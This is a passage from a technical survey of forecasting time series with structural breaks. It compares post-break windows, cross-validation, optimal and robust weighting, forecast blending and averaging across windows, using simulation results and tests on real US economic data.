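The worst result in the table is the 21% loss from using the estimated post-break window when only the noise increased. Pesaran and Timmermann attribute it to the dating method's failure to detect the change in variance. That can't be the whole explanation, because a forecaster who found no break would have used the full sample and lost nothing. In some samples the method must have found a coefficient change that had not happened, so the forecaster discarded the more precise early data.

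Similar simulations by Altansukh and Osborn (2021), in *Using structural break inference for forecasting time series*, support this explanation. When the noise standard deviation quadrupled halfway through the sample, a test designed to allow for changing variance wrongly found a coefficient break in 28% of samples. The post-break forecast's MSFE was 18.5% higher than the full-sample forecast's. When they tested for a variance break first and adjusted the data for it, false detections fell to 16.5% and the difference in MSFE fell to 8%.

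Cross-validation did much better when the break came halfway through the sample. After *a* fell to 0.7, its MSFE ratio was 0.623, slightly better than the estimated post-break window's 0.630. It did worse after late breaks mainly because of the reserved test period. With a break after observation 75, no window could start late enough for the break date to matter, so the MSFE was the same whether or not the forecaster knew the date. The error-weighted average has the same limitation, which probably explains why it did worse than the simple average after late breaks.

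Pesaran and Timmermann favour estimating the break date and then using cross-validation to choose among windows that start no later than the break. This combination lost only about 2% when the noise increased, so it is safer than the post-break window in that case. But it did worse than the post-break window after the late fall in *a* to 0.7, with an MSFE ratio of 0.831 compared with 0.649.

### The cost of estimating the date

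The smallest change in b, from 1 to 1.5, shows most clearly how much accuracy the forecaster loses by having to estimate the date.

| Observations | Break after | Post-break window, known date | Post-break window, estimated date | Simple average, no date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 0.911 | 0.957 | 0.931 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.803 | 0.862 | 0.825 |
| 100 | 75 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.791 |
| 200 | 50 | 0.916 | 0.924 | 0.926 |
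| 200 | 100 | 0.786 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| 200 | 150 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.764 |

With a break after observation 75 of 100, a forecaster who knew the date could reduce the MSFE by 25%. The reduction was 14% when the date had to be estimated, and 21% with the simple average, which does not try to date the break.

With 200 observations, the forecaster could date the same break more reliably, and the post-break window did slightly better than the simple average. A larger break has a similar effect. When b rose to 2 after observation 75 of 100, estimating the date raised the MSFE ratio only from 0.369 to 0.400, while the simple average's ratio was 0.563. So the simple average is most useful when the break is large enough to affect forecasts but still hard to date.

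### Why the trade-off window disappoints

Of the five procedures, only the trade-off window is designed to balance bias against estimation variance directly. After a change in the coefficients, it usually did slightly worse than the plain post-break window, even when the forecaster knew the break date. When a fell to 0.7 after observation 75, the ratios were 0.592 for the trade-off window and 0.568 for the post-break window.

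After a large break, even the ideal window barely improves on the post-break window. To use the formula, however, the forecaster has to estimate the size of the shift, and an estimate that is too low does more damage than one that is too high. In the running example with a shift of 0.5, where the post-break MSFE is 1.05, estimates of 0.25 and 0.75 are equally likely. With an estimate of 0.75, the forecaster would keep about one old observation and the MSFE would be 1.048. With an estimate of 0.25, the forecaster would keep about 13 and the MSFE would be 1.07. (These figures treat the error in the estimate as independent of the data in the window.)

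Errors in estimating the break date add to the problem. When b changed after observation 75 of 100, the estimated date averaged 62 for the larger changes. The estimated post-break window therefore often already included data from before the break, and the formula could only add more. The trade-off window did better mainly when the noise variance changed and the coefficients did not.

### How large were the simulated breaks?

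These simulations are little evidence against ignoring small breaks, because even the breaks that Pesaran and Timmermann call small are fairly large. Knowing the date of a break can't bring the MSFE below the noise variance, so if it reduces the MSFE by 25%, the full-sample MSFE must be at least a third higher than the noise variance. In the running example, this would require a shift of about 0.7, roughly twice the size at which the two forecasts are equally accurate when the forecaster has to estimate the date.

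Altansukh and Osborn's detection rates are consistent with this. With 100 observations and a break in the middle, their test detected the rise in b to 1.5 in 89% of samples and the fall in a to 0.7 in 99%, but a test would usually miss a break of the break-even size.

Altansukh and Osborn also simulated a break that was harder to detect, a rise in the intercept from 0.5 to 1.3 halfway through the sample. Their test found it in 62% of samples. The estimated post-break window was no better than the full sample, with an MSFE ratio of 1.008. Cross-validation still reduced the MSFE by 5%, and the simple average by 7%. The forecaster could therefore still benefit from giving old data less weight, but not from discarding everything before the estimated break date.

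In one of Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations with two breaks, ignoring the breaks barely reduced forecast accuracy. The coefficient a rose from 0.3 to 0.5 a third of the way through the sample and returned to 0.3 after two thirds. With 100 observations, the MSFE ratio was 1.015 for the estimated post-break window, 1.001 for cross-validation and 0.980 for the simple average. Even a forecaster who knew the date of the second break would have gained only about 1% by using just the data after it, because the data from before the first break followed the same relationship as the data after the second.

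### How reliable is cross-validation?

Cross-validation ranks windows by their errors over a short test period, so the ranking depends partly on luck. Suppose one forecast equals the true mean and another is always 0.2 too high, with a noise variance of 1. The second forecast's expected squared error is 0.04 higher, but over 25 test observations, noise typically shifts the difference in average squared error by about 0.08 in either direction. The worse forecast would look better in about 31% of samples, or about 38% with only ten test observations. A longer test period reduces this risk but makes it harder to adapt to a late break.

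Hirano and Wright (2018) studied this problem in *Analyzing Cross-Validation for Forecasting with Structural Instability*. Some of their simulations use a mean plus independent noise, as in the running example. The mean shifts once in some cases and takes a small random step every period in others, and some of these changes are small enough to ignore. Hirano and Wright reserved only the last 10% of the sample for cross-validation.

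The table converts their results for 100 observations to MSFEs with a noise variance of 1. The full-sample figures come from a direct calculation.

| Method | No change | Shift of 1 after 50 | Shift of 1 after 75 | Steps of 0.01 | Steps of 0.05 | Steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 1.010 | 1.260 | 1.573 | 1.013 | 1.095 | 1.348 |
| Post-break window, always assuming one break | 1.054 | 1.022 | 1.047 | 1.054 | 1.073 | 1.154 |
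| Post-break window, only if the forecaster finds a break | 1.014 | 1.028 | 1.071 | 1.018 | 1.074 | 1.156 |
| Trade-off window, always assuming one break | 1.035 | 1.024 | 1.054 | 1.036 | 1.065 | 1.153 |
| Cross-validation | 1.044 | 1.065 | 1.076 | 1.045 | 1.068 | 1.118 |

The step sizes are standard deviations. With steps of 0.01, the mean typically ends up only about 0.1 from where it started, and the full sample beat every other method in the table. Cross-validation raised the MSFE by about 0.03 in this case. With steps of 0.05, every other method beat the full sample, and they differed little from one another.

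The post-break windows did best when the mean shifted once, because the forecaster was right to look for a single break. Cross-validation did best when the mean drifted quickly. It best suits a forecaster who expects substantial change but does not know what form it will take.

The trade-off window looks better here than in Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, at least when there was no shift. Hirano and Wright's forecaster always assumed a break, so the plain post-break window often discarded good data, and the formula restored some of it. Pesaran and Timmermann's forecaster kept the full sample unless the dating method found a break, which left less for the formula to correct.

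Hirano and Wright also proposed a version of cross-validation that depends less on which window has the lowest test error. The forecaster turns each window's test errors into a weight and uses the weighted average of all the starting points. When there was no break, this reduced the MSFE from 1.044 to 1.017. But averaging pulls the starting point towards the middle of the sample, and it raised the MSFE from 1.076 to 1.167 when there was a shift at observation 75.

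### Choosing a window when the coefficients change gradually

*Rolling window selection for out-of-sample forecasting with time-varying parameters* (Inoue, Jin and Rossi, 2014) assumes that the coefficients change smoothly over time, so there is no break date to find and even fairly recent data are slightly out of date.

If a forecaster uses the last R of T observations, the estimation variance is proportional to 1/R and the bias grows with R/T. The variance plus the squared bias is smallest when R is proportional to T^(2/3). If the sample becomes ten times longer, the best window becomes about 4.6 times longer, so it covers a smaller share of the data.

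This result does not determine the best length for a particular series, because that also depends on how fast the coefficients are changing. For example, suppose a mean rises in a straight line by a total of g over 100 observations, and the noise variance is 1. If g is 1, the best window contains about 27 observations and has an MSFE of 1.055, compared with 1.26 for the full sample. If g is 0.25, the best window contains about 68 observations and has an MSFE of 1.022, compared with 1.026 for the full sample, so ignoring the change barely increases the error. If g is below about 0.14, using all the data gives the lowest MSFE.

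Inoue and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

1. Test whether the coefficients are constant. If the test does not reject this at the 5% level, use the full sample.
2. Otherwise, choose a preliminary window by cross-validation.
3. In that window, fit a model whose coefficients follow a straight line over time, and use their values at the end of the sample to make a reference forecast.
4. Make an ordinary forecast from each of a range of window lengths, and choose the one closest to the reference forecast. With 100 observations, the lengths run from about 32 to 86.

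Inoue and colleagues prove that, in very long samples, the chosen window does essentially as well as the best one. The proof requires the preliminary window to be much longer than the final one, which is impossible with 100 observations if the final window can contain 86. The quality of the reference forecast also matters a great deal. If an ordinary window gives exactly the same forecast as the reference, the forecaster uses that forecast.

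They tested the procedure on 5,000 simulated samples per case. The next table shows some of their results for 100 observations, converted to MSFEs relative to the full-sample forecast. The slope in the table is the coefficient a in the two-variable model above.

| What changes | Post-break window, estimated date | Cross-validation, no date | Simple average, no date | Inoue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
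| Nothing | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| A simple mean rises steadily | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Slope falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Slope falls from 0.9 to 0.5 after observation 75 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Slope falls from 0.9 to 0.5 after observation 95 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Slope takes very small random steps from 0.9 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.08 |

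The procedure did slightly better than cross-validation when the coefficients changed steadily, and its advantage was larger with 200 observations. The gain for the steadily rising mean was large partly because the mean rose by about 3.5 noise standard deviations over the sample.

After an abrupt break at observation 75, the post-break window was clearly better. But when only five observations followed the break, trying to date the break made the forecast worse than ignoring it did. In the last row, the slope typically moved only about 0.1 over the whole sample, and none of the four procedures beat the full sample.

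Inoue and colleagues also forecast US output growth and inflation from 1984 to 2014. For output growth, their procedure generally gave a lower root mean squared error than a fixed ten-year window, by about 5% for a first-order autoregression. The procedure made little difference for inflation one quarter ahead. They did not compare it with using the full sample, so these results provide little evidence on whether to ignore breaks. The procedure uses the full sample when the first test finds no instability, so some of the improvement could have come from using more old data.

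Hirano and Wright compared window selection with using the full sample, using first-order autoregressions for 210 quarterly US series. The average root mean squared error was 1.7% higher than with the full sample when they used cross-validation, and 0.3% higher when they used Inoue and colleagues' procedure. It was 3.7% higher when they assumed one break in every series and discarded the data before it. When they looked for breaks and kept the full sample if they found none, as in 68% of the series, average accuracy was the same as when they always used the full sample.

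### Searching backwards from the present

Before developing these procedures, Pesaran and Timmermann (1999) proposed finding the start of the current regime by working backwards through the data, in *Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window*. An ordinary CUSUM test adds up a model's errors from the beginning of the sample. Their reversed version starts with the newest observations and adds older ones until the accumulated errors become too large to attribute to chance.

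In the running example, the forecaster would start at observation 100 and work back. The errors would average about zero back to observation 81. From observation 80 backwards they would tend to have the same sign, so their running total would drift away from zero. If the shift is large enough, the total eventually crosses a threshold and the forecaster stops.

This approach concentrates on the most recent break, so a larger break decades earlier is less likely to mislead the forecaster. A break with only a few observations after it is still hard to detect, because the backward search starts from a very small sample. CUSUM tests are also poor at detecting slope changes that leave the mean unchanged.

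Pesaran and Timmermann (2002) applied the method to stock returns in *Market timing and return prediction under model instability*. They used the reversed test to date the latest break, estimated the forecasting model on the data after it, and compared the results with those from Bai and Perron's method and a time-varying-parameter model. They report considerable gains in market timing, broadly the ability to predict when the market will do well or badly. A forecast can improve market timing without lowering the MSFE, since an investor may only need to get the direction of the return right.

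## Does weighting or averaging beat choosing between the full sample and the post-break sample?

An estimation window gives each past observation either full weight or none. A forecaster can instead keep every observation and give older ones less weight. If the break's date and size are known, the optimal weights give a lower MSFE than any window. Much of that advantage disappears when the date has to be estimated, and simple schemes that don't use a break date often do better.

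### The best weights for a known break

Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derived the weights that minimise the MSFE. After a single shift in the mean, pre-break observations share one weight and post-break observations share another, larger one. Observations from the same side of the break have the same bias and noise, so they are best weighted equally. Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, had earlier proposed a similar scheme with one weight for each stretch between breaks.

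In the running example, if the mean shifts by 0.25, the best weights are 0.5% for each of the 80 old observations and 3% for each of the 20 new ones. This gives the old data 40% of the total weight, the same share as in the best estimation window for this shift, so the two forecasts have the same bias. But the window puts that 40% on about 13 old observations, while the optimal weights spread it over all 80. This lowers the estimation variance from 0.03 to 0.02 and the MSFE from 1.04 to 1.03.

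The weights also account for changes in the noise variance. If nothing else has changed, each observation's weight is inversely proportional to the noise variance in its period. In the earlier example where the variance fell from 4 to 1, giving each old observation a quarter of the weight of a new one reduces the estimation variance of the full-sample average from 0.034 to 0.025. With these weights, a few noisy old observations can no longer make the forecast worse.

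With two breaks, the newest observations may not get the largest weights. Pesaran and colleagues give an example with 100 observations and breaks after observations 30 and 60. The mean was half a noise standard deviation below its current level in the first period and 1.5 standard deviations above it in the second. The best weights are about 1.4% for each observation in the first period, 0.5% in the second and 1.1% in the third. Data from the first period pull the forecast down and data from the second pull it up, so the two biases almost cancel. These weights give an MSFE of 1.011, compared with 1.025 for an average of the last 40 observations. This works only if the forecaster knows the sizes of both shifts fairly accurately.

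In a regression, the best weights also depend on the current values of the predictors. With several predictors, the rule of one weight per period is exact only in large samples.

### The same forecast as a blend

Boot and Pick show that, after a single break that leaves the noise variance unchanged, the optimally weighted forecast is a weighted average of the full-sample and post-break forecasts.

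Let w be the weight on the full-sample forecast. The full-sample forecast has a squared bias of 0.64d² and the post-break forecast has none, so the blend has a squared bias of 0.64w²d². Its estimation variance is 0.01 + 0.04(1 − w)², which rises from 0.01 for the full sample alone to 0.05 for the post-break sample alone. Adding the noise gives

MSFE = 1.01 + 0.64w²d² + 0.04(1 − w)²

This is lowest when w = 1/(1 + 16d²). The standardised break size, s, is d/0.25 in this example, so 16d² is s² and the rule becomes

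weight on the full-sample forecast = 1/(1 + s²)

Boot and Pick derive the same rule for regressions in general, as a large-sample approximation. At s = 1, the full-sample and post-break forecasts are equally accurate, and the rule gives each half the weight. In the running example, s = 1 corresponds to d = 0.25, where the blend's MSFE is 1.03, compared with 1.05 for either forecast alone. At d = 0.5, the full-sample forecast gets 20% of the weight, and the blend's MSFE is 1.042, compared with 1.05 for the post-break forecast and 1.17 for the full-sample forecast.

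The gain over the better of the two forecasts is at most 0.02 in this example. It is largest at the break-even point, where a forecaster has the least reason to prefer either one.

### What happens when the forecaster has to estimate the break

In practice, the forecaster has to replace s² with an estimate. Boot and Pick use the break statistic at the estimated date, which is the largest value across the candidate dates. This puts too little weight on the full sample when the break is small. Even with a known date, the statistic exceeds s² by 1 on average because of noise, and searching for the largest value adds more. With no break and 15% trimming, the largest statistic for a single coefficient averages about 4. A statistic of 4 gives the full sample a weight of 20%, but the right weight with no break is 100%.

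Boot and Pick simulated how large a break has to be before the blend forecasts better than the full sample. The table compares these thresholds with those for the post-break forecast, both measured in standardised break sizes.

| Break after this share of the sample | Blend ties with full sample | Post-break forecast ties with full sample |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.81 | 2.99 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 1.95 |
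| 80% | 1.15 | 1.31 |
| 85% | 1.03 | 1.18 |

Blending lowers the threshold only slightly. In the running example, the mean has to shift by about 0.29 before the blend forecasts better than the full sample, compared with 0.33 for the post-break forecast. If the forecaster searches for the break in all but the first and last 5% of the sample, these figures rise to 0.41 and 0.46. With known parameters, the blend would be at least as good as the full sample for a shift of any size.

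The blend does much better against the post-break forecast. In Boot and Pick's simulations, it had the lower MSFE for nearly all break sizes and dates, and the post-break forecast was slightly better only after large, late breaks. A forecaster still has to decide whether to model a break, but one who does should usually blend.

Boot and Pick also tried blending on 130 monthly US series. When an ordinary sup-Wald test found a break, blending lowered the MSFE by just under 2% on average compared with the post-break forecast. This average excludes forecasts for which none of their tests found a break. When their stricter test found a break, blending made almost no difference, because that test rejects only when the statistic is large, and the blend then gives the full sample little weight (only 6% at a statistic of 15).

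### Hansen's more cautious average

Hansen (2009), in *Averaging Estimators for Regressions with a Possible Structural Break*, also averages a model with a break and a model without one, but accounts for the search for the break date when setting the weights. He chooses the weights with a Mallows criterion, which adds a penalty to the sum of squared residuals because extra parameters improve the fit to the sample even if they are useless.

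A model with an estimated break date needs a larger penalty than its number of coefficients would suggest, because searching over dates also improves the fit. The right penalty depends on the size of the break, which the forecaster does not know. For one coefficient and 15% trimming, the extra penalty should be about 4 if there is no break. It should be 1 if the break is so large that its date is obvious. Hansen uses the midpoint, 2.49. If F is the largest break statistic, minimising the criterion gives

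weight on the full-sample estimates = 2.49/F

When F is below 2.49, the forecaster uses only the full sample. The next table compares the weights from the two rules for a simple mean.

| Largest break statistic | Full-sample weight, Boot and Pick | Full-sample weight, Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 62% |
| 9 | 10% | 28% |
| 16 | 6% | 16% |

A statistic of 9 is just significant at the 5% level in the sup-Wald test. A forecaster who uses that test to choose between the two models would switch entirely from one to the other at about this value, whereas Hansen's weights change gradually.

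Hansen compared the methods by maximum regret, the largest amount by which a method's error can exceed that of the best possible average. With one coefficient, 100 observations and a noise variance of 1, the maximum regret in mean squared error was about 0.21 for always estimating a break, 0.18 for a pre-test and 0.05 for Hansen's average. With ten coefficients, the figures were about 0.99, 0.46 and 0.08.

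This is indirect evidence about forecasts, because Hansen measured errors in the estimated change at the break. A forecaster needs the current coefficients, and can estimate them well after an early break even if the size of the change is uncertain. The Mallows criterion is also designed to fit the whole sample well, while a forecast depends only on the parameters at the end of the sample. Still, Hansen's average corrects the main fault in the simpler rule, which treats a break date found by searching the data as if it had been known in advance.

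### Weights that need no break date

Pesaran and colleagues took a different approach to uncertainty about the date. They treated every possible break date as equally likely and averaged the optimal weights over all of them. In a long sample, the weight on observation t is then roughly

−log(1 − t/T)/T

where log is the natural logarithm. They call these robust weights. With 100 observations, the newest observation gets about 4.5% of the weight, observation 50 gets 0.7% and the oldest gets 0.01%.

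The formula does not include the size of the break. For any given date, a break of fixed size becomes easy to detect as the sample grows, and the optimal weights approach those of the post-break forecast. Pesaran and colleagues conclude that knowing the date generally matters more than knowing the exact size. This is less true of small breaks. If the mean has hardly moved, equal weights are close to optimal whatever the date, but the robust weights still favour the newest data.

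Averaging forecasts across estimation windows gives almost the same weights. Pesaran and Timmermann had already proposed this average and tested it in simulations, and Pesaran and Pick (2010) worked out its theory in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*. Each window is a guess that the break came just before the window starts, so a simple average over windows of every length treats all those guesses as equally likely.

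Pesaran and Pick proved that, after a single shift in the mean, the average always has a smaller bias than the longest window in it, provided that window includes pre-break data. A window's bias grows with its share of pre-break data, so adding shorter windows reduces the bias. But the estimation variance may increase. In the running example, with windows of 5 to 100 observations, the bias falls from 0.80d to 0.50d and the estimation variance rises from 0.010 to 0.018.

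Exponential smoothing is an older way of down-weighting the past. Each observation gets γ times the weight of the one after it, with γ between 0 and 1. Stock and Watson's inflation forecasts have the same form. Pesaran and colleagues show that these weights are close to optimal in a long sample if the mean takes a small random step every period. The best γ then satisfies

(1 − γ)/√γ = standard deviation of a step / standard deviation of the noise

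A γ of 0.95 therefore suits a mean whose steps are about 5% as large as the noise, and a γ of 0.98 suits steps of about 2%. With γ = 0.95, the weights halve every 13 or 14 observations. Old observations count for almost nothing, so the estimation variance never falls below about 2.6% of the noise variance, however long the sample.

The next table applies the two papers' formulas to the running example. The first two methods use the true break date, and the optimal weights also use the true size of the shift. The last three methods use neither.

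| Shift d | Full sample | Post-break, known date | Optimal weights, known date and size | Robust weights | Average across windows | Exponential smoothing, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.010 | 1.050 | 1.010 | 1.020 | 1.018 | 1.026 |
| 0.1 | 1.016 | 1.050 | 1.016 | 1.022 | 1.020 | 1.027 |
| 0.25 | 1.050 | 1.050 | 1.030 | 1.034 | 1.034 | 1.034 |
| 0.5 | 1.170 | 1.050 | 1.042 | 1.077 | 1.081 | 1.057 |
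| 1 | 1.650 | 1.050 | 1.048 | 1.249 | 1.270 | 1.152 |
| 2 | 3.570 | 1.050 | 1.049 | 1.934 | 2.026 | 1.529 |

At a shift of 0.25, the three methods that don't require a break date are nearly as accurate as the optimal weights, and more accurate than the post-break forecast with a known date. Averaging across windows improves on the full sample once the shift exceeds about 0.14, a much lower threshold than for the post-break forecast. So giving old data less weight can improve forecasts even when a break is too small to be worth dating.

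If there was no shift, averaging across windows raises the MSFE by only 0.008. After a large shift, averaging removes much of the error caused by ignoring the break, but the remaining error keeps growing with the size of the shift because fixed weights always leave some pre-break data in the forecast, however obvious the break becomes.

Exponential smoothing does better than the other two after large shifts because γ = 0.95 discounts old data quickly. With γ = 0.99, its MSFE after a shift of 1 would be 1.52. Pesaran and Pick found that the choice of γ affected smoothing forecasts much more than the choice of the shortest window affected averaged forecasts, so averaging is easier to use without knowing how the series changes.

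### How the methods compare in simulations

Pesaran and colleagues tested these methods on simulated series, each made up of a mean plus noise, with 10,000 samples for each case. In some cases the mean shifted once, and in others it took a random step every period. The table gives each method's MSFE divided by that of the full-sample forecast, for samples of 100 observations. Shifts and steps are measured in standard deviations of the noise, and all the shifts come after observation 90.

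| Method | What the forecaster must know or estimate | Steps of 0.02 | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Steps of 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-break window | Break date | 1.128 | 1.030 | 0.747 | 0.262 | 0.528 |
| Optimal weights | Break date, size of the shift, noise variances | 1.107 | 1.014 | 0.737 | 0.263 | 0.526 |
| Robust weights, any date | Nothing | 0.999 | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.662 | 0.626 |
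| Robust weights, late break | That any break came between 75% and 98% of the way through | 1.052 | 0.884 | 0.619 | 0.316 | 0.471 |
| Average across windows | Shortest window | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.831 | 0.706 | 0.649 |
| Exponential smoothing | γ, estimated from the data | 1.014 | 0.984 | 0.847 | 0.337 | 0.469 |

With steps of 0.02, the mean typically moves only about 0.2 over the whole sample, so this column is close to the case of no break. A forecaster who knew the exact step size could have reduced the MSFE by only 0.4%. Estimating a break raised the MSFE by more than 10%, while the robust weights and the average across windows did not raise it.

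A shift of 0.5 after observation 90 has a standardised size of 1.5. The optimal weights would have lowered the MSFE by 12.5% if the forecaster had known the break's date and size. When these were estimated, the optimal weights raised the MSFE by 1.4%. The robust weights, which require neither estimate, lowered it by 7%.

The ranking reversed for the largest shift, where the forecaster could date the break accurately. The estimated optimal weights cut the MSFE by 74%, compared with 34% for the robust weights. But the optimal weights were hardly better than the post-break window, because the best weight on old data is close to zero after a large shift.

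Exponential smoothing with an estimated γ adapted well to the largest shift and to rapid drift. But estimating γ can also make forecasts much less accurate. In similar simulations with one predictor, Pesaran and colleagues used exponentially declining weights and chose the rate of decline by cross-validation on the last 25 observations. After a slope change of 0.5 at observation 90, the MSFE was 9% higher than with the full sample. With samples of 50 observations, it was about 30% higher.

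Pesaran and Pick ran a simulation with the same sample size and break date as the running example. For shifts between 0.1 and 0.4, the post-break forecast with an estimated date had an MSFE 0.13 to 0.16 higher than the forecast averaged across windows. At a shift of 1, the post-break forecast was slightly better. The gap for small shifts is surprisingly large, since Pesaran and Timmermann had found that estimating a post-break window made forecasts only about 2% worse when there was no break. Pesaran and Pick allowed estimated breaks within five observations of the end, which probably led to more false breaks and very short windows, although they report similar results with other settings.

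### Using a confidence set for the break date

A forecaster who doesn't know the break date may still be able to rule out part of the sample. Pesaran and colleagues suggest taking a range of dates from a confidence interval and averaging the optimal weights only over that range. They did not test this, but the table's late-break row shows how much a correct range can help. For a shift of 1, it lowered the MSFE ratio from 0.805 to 0.619, while estimating a single date gave 0.737.

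Assuming a range of break dates is only useful if a break occurred. In the running example, weights that assume a break between observations 75 and 98 give an MSFE of about 1.07 for any shift in the mean up to 2. This is better than the 1.25 from the ordinary robust weights when the shift is 1, but worse than the 1.01 from the full sample when the mean never shifted.

The usual confidence interval is risky to use for the range of break dates because it is too short when breaks are small. Elliott and Müller's confidence set is more reliable. Averaging over this set would concentrate the weights on the newer data after a large, recent break, but would give nearly the same weights as the ordinary robust method after a small break, because the set would then exclude so few dates.

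### Forecasts of output growth and stock returns

Pesaran and colleagues also forecast GDP growth in nine industrial countries from the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The data began in 1979, and the forecasts ran from 1994 to 2009. The table shows MSFEs relative to the full-sample forecast, averaged across countries.

| Method | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
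|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-break window, estimated dates | 1.191 | 1.154 | 1.133 | 1.074 |
| Optimal weights, estimated breaks | 0.974 | 1.082 | 1.087 | 1.069 |
| Robust weights | 0.915 | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Average across windows | 0.991 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Exponential weights, separate rate for each country | 4.389 | 1.456 | 1.336 | 1.507 |
| Exponential weights, same rate for all countries | 0.924 | 1.392 | 1.365 | 2.024 |

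The robust weights did best at every horizon, and the improvement was statistically significant one and two quarters ahead. But the test assumes that forecast errors are independent across countries, which is doubtful because the forecasts include the global recession of 2008–09. The years 2007 to 2009 account for more than half of the squared error in the one-quarter-ahead forecasts.

One quarter ahead, the robust weights improved on the full sample by 4% to 9% in all three subperiods examined. The results at longer horizons were less consistent. From 2001 to 2006, their four-quarter forecasts had an MSFE 10% higher than the full sample's, or 32% higher when the average gave larger economies more weight.

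Pesaran and Pick applied their methods to weekly returns on stock-index futures in 20 markets, with data up to November 2008. Averaging across windows within an expanding sample gave a root mean squared error about 3% lower than that of the post-break forecast with estimated break dates, and the improvement was significant in nine markets. The error was only 0.1% lower than that of an ordinary expanding window, and the difference was not significant in any market.

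## Does ignoring breaks improve forecasts of real data?

Other researchers have compared forecasting methods on many more real series than Pesaran and Pick's 20 markets. Most compared one way of handling breaks with another, and few reported separate results for forecasts that used all the data.

### Boot and Pick's test on 130 monthly series

Boot and Pick applied their forecast-based test to 130 monthly US series, which cover output, employment, consumption, orders, money, interest and exchange rates, prices and the stock market. They forecast one month ahead from July 1970 to October 2015, using autoregressions with one lag and with six. Each month they re-estimated the model on the latest ten years of data (120 observations), allowing for one break, in the intercept only. They kept the window this short to make a second break less likely.

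For each month's forecast, Boot and Pick used a pre-test to choose between the post-break data and the whole ten years. They tried both the ordinary sup-Wald test and their own test, which tests for breaks large enough to make the post-break forecast more accurate. In their online appendix, they repeated this with 20-year windows.

| | One lag, 10 years | Six lags, 10 years | One lag, 20 years | Six lags, 20 years |
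|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows in which the sup-Wald test finds a break | 21.9% | 11.4% | 18.3% | 8.6% |
| Windows in which Boot and Pick's test finds a break | 10.2% | 3.7% | 8.7% | 2.8% |
| Reduction in MSFE from using their test instead | 5.2% | 7.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

The reductions in the last row are averages across series. They exclude forecasts for which none of the tests found a break, because the competing forecasts are then identical. If squared errors were similar in the excluded windows, the average reduction across all forecasts with ten-year windows would be only about 1%.

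Boot and Pick describe the improvements with 20-year windows as slightly smaller than those with ten-year windows, but for the one-lag model the improvement shrank by almost three quarters. The ordinary test probably does less harm in a longer window because more data remain when it wrongly detects a break. With 15% trimming, a forecaster who discards the data before the apparent break still has at least 36 months in a 20-year window, compared with 18 in a ten-year one.

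The gains also varied across types of series. With ten-year windows, they were largest for interest and exchange rates, at 12.2% with one lag and 14.9% with six. For output and income, they were 2.8% and 5.1%. In some labour-market and consumption series, Boot and Pick's test found a break in up to 70% of the windows for the one-lag model. It found hardly any breaks in prices or the stock market. For prices, this may be partly because the standard transformation uses changes in inflation, which removes most shifts in the level of inflation.

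The two tests disagreed most between 1985 and 2009, when the sup-Wald test found many more breaks. Around 2009 they found similar numbers. After 2010, Boot and Pick's test found far fewer breaks that mattered for forecasting, while the sup-Wald test still found many. Boot and Pick think this is because only their test accounts for the smaller effect that breaks early in the window have on the forecast.

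### The missing comparison

These results support ignoring some breaks. When both tests find a break, both forecasts use post-break data, so the gain must come from windows where the tests disagree. In at least half of the windows where the sup-Wald test found a break in the one-lag model, Boot and Pick's test found none. With six lags, the share was at least two thirds. So most of the gain probably came from using all ten years of data despite a statistically significant break.

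But this compares two pre-tests. Neither the paper nor its appendix includes a forecaster who never models breaks. That forecaster would have made the same forecasts as Boot and Pick in about 90% of windows with one lag and 96% with six. We don't know whether modelling the break helped in the other 10% and 4%, where it was large enough to matter according to their test. There are theoretical reasons to think it did, but Boot and Pick do not check this against the outcomes. They also report no significance tests for the differences in MSFE.

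Boot and Pick's "full sample" is also only a moving ten-year window, so it excludes any older break. In Stock and Watson's experiment, recursive estimation usually forecast slightly better than a ten-year window, so a forecaster who ignores breaks may be able to do better than Boot and Pick's benchmark.

Hirano and Wright came closer to making the missing comparison. They found that searching for a break first did not, on average, produce better forecasts than always using the full sample. But they used an ordinary search for breaks, not a test of whether the break matters for the forecast.

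Boot and Pick's appendix also suggests that what a forecaster does after finding a break can matter as much as which test found it. When a test found a break, they used Inoue and colleagues' method to choose the estimation window instead of discarding all the pre-break data. This lowered the MSFE by 8.4% with one lag and 8.2% with six when they used the ordinary test to detect breaks. Also switching to Boot and Pick's own test increased the reductions to 10.2% and 11.0%.

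### Formal break models against simpler methods

Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2015), in *The contribution of structural break models to forecasting macroeconomic series*, tested models that estimate when past breaks happened and how the parameters changed, and that also allow for new breaks during the forecast period. They used 39 quarterly US series from 1959 to 2011 and monthly versions of 21 of them, for a total of 60. The forecasts start in 1980 and are for one quarter and one year ahead for the quarterly series, and one month and one year ahead for the monthly ones.

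The study covers four kinds of break model, which differ mainly in how they link the parameters before and after a break:

- In Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann's model, the parameters of every regime come from one common distribution. After a new break, they are as likely to resemble those of the 1950s as those of the last decade.
- In a version of Koop and Potter's model, the parameters after a break are centred on those of the regime just before it.
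- In Giordani and Kohn's model, the coefficients and the noise variance can each jump in any period, and one can jump without the other.
- The fourth is a time-varying-parameter model in which the noise variance can drift as well as the coefficients.

The simpler methods were autoregressions with rolling windows of three to ten years, recursive autoregressions, and the trend model with changing variances that Stock and Watson had used for inflation. Bauwens and colleagues call all of these "no-break" models because none contains a formal break process, but only the recursive autoregressions ignore breaks in the sense of giving all past data equal weight. A five-year window adapts quickly to a break, and the trend model allows for change every period.

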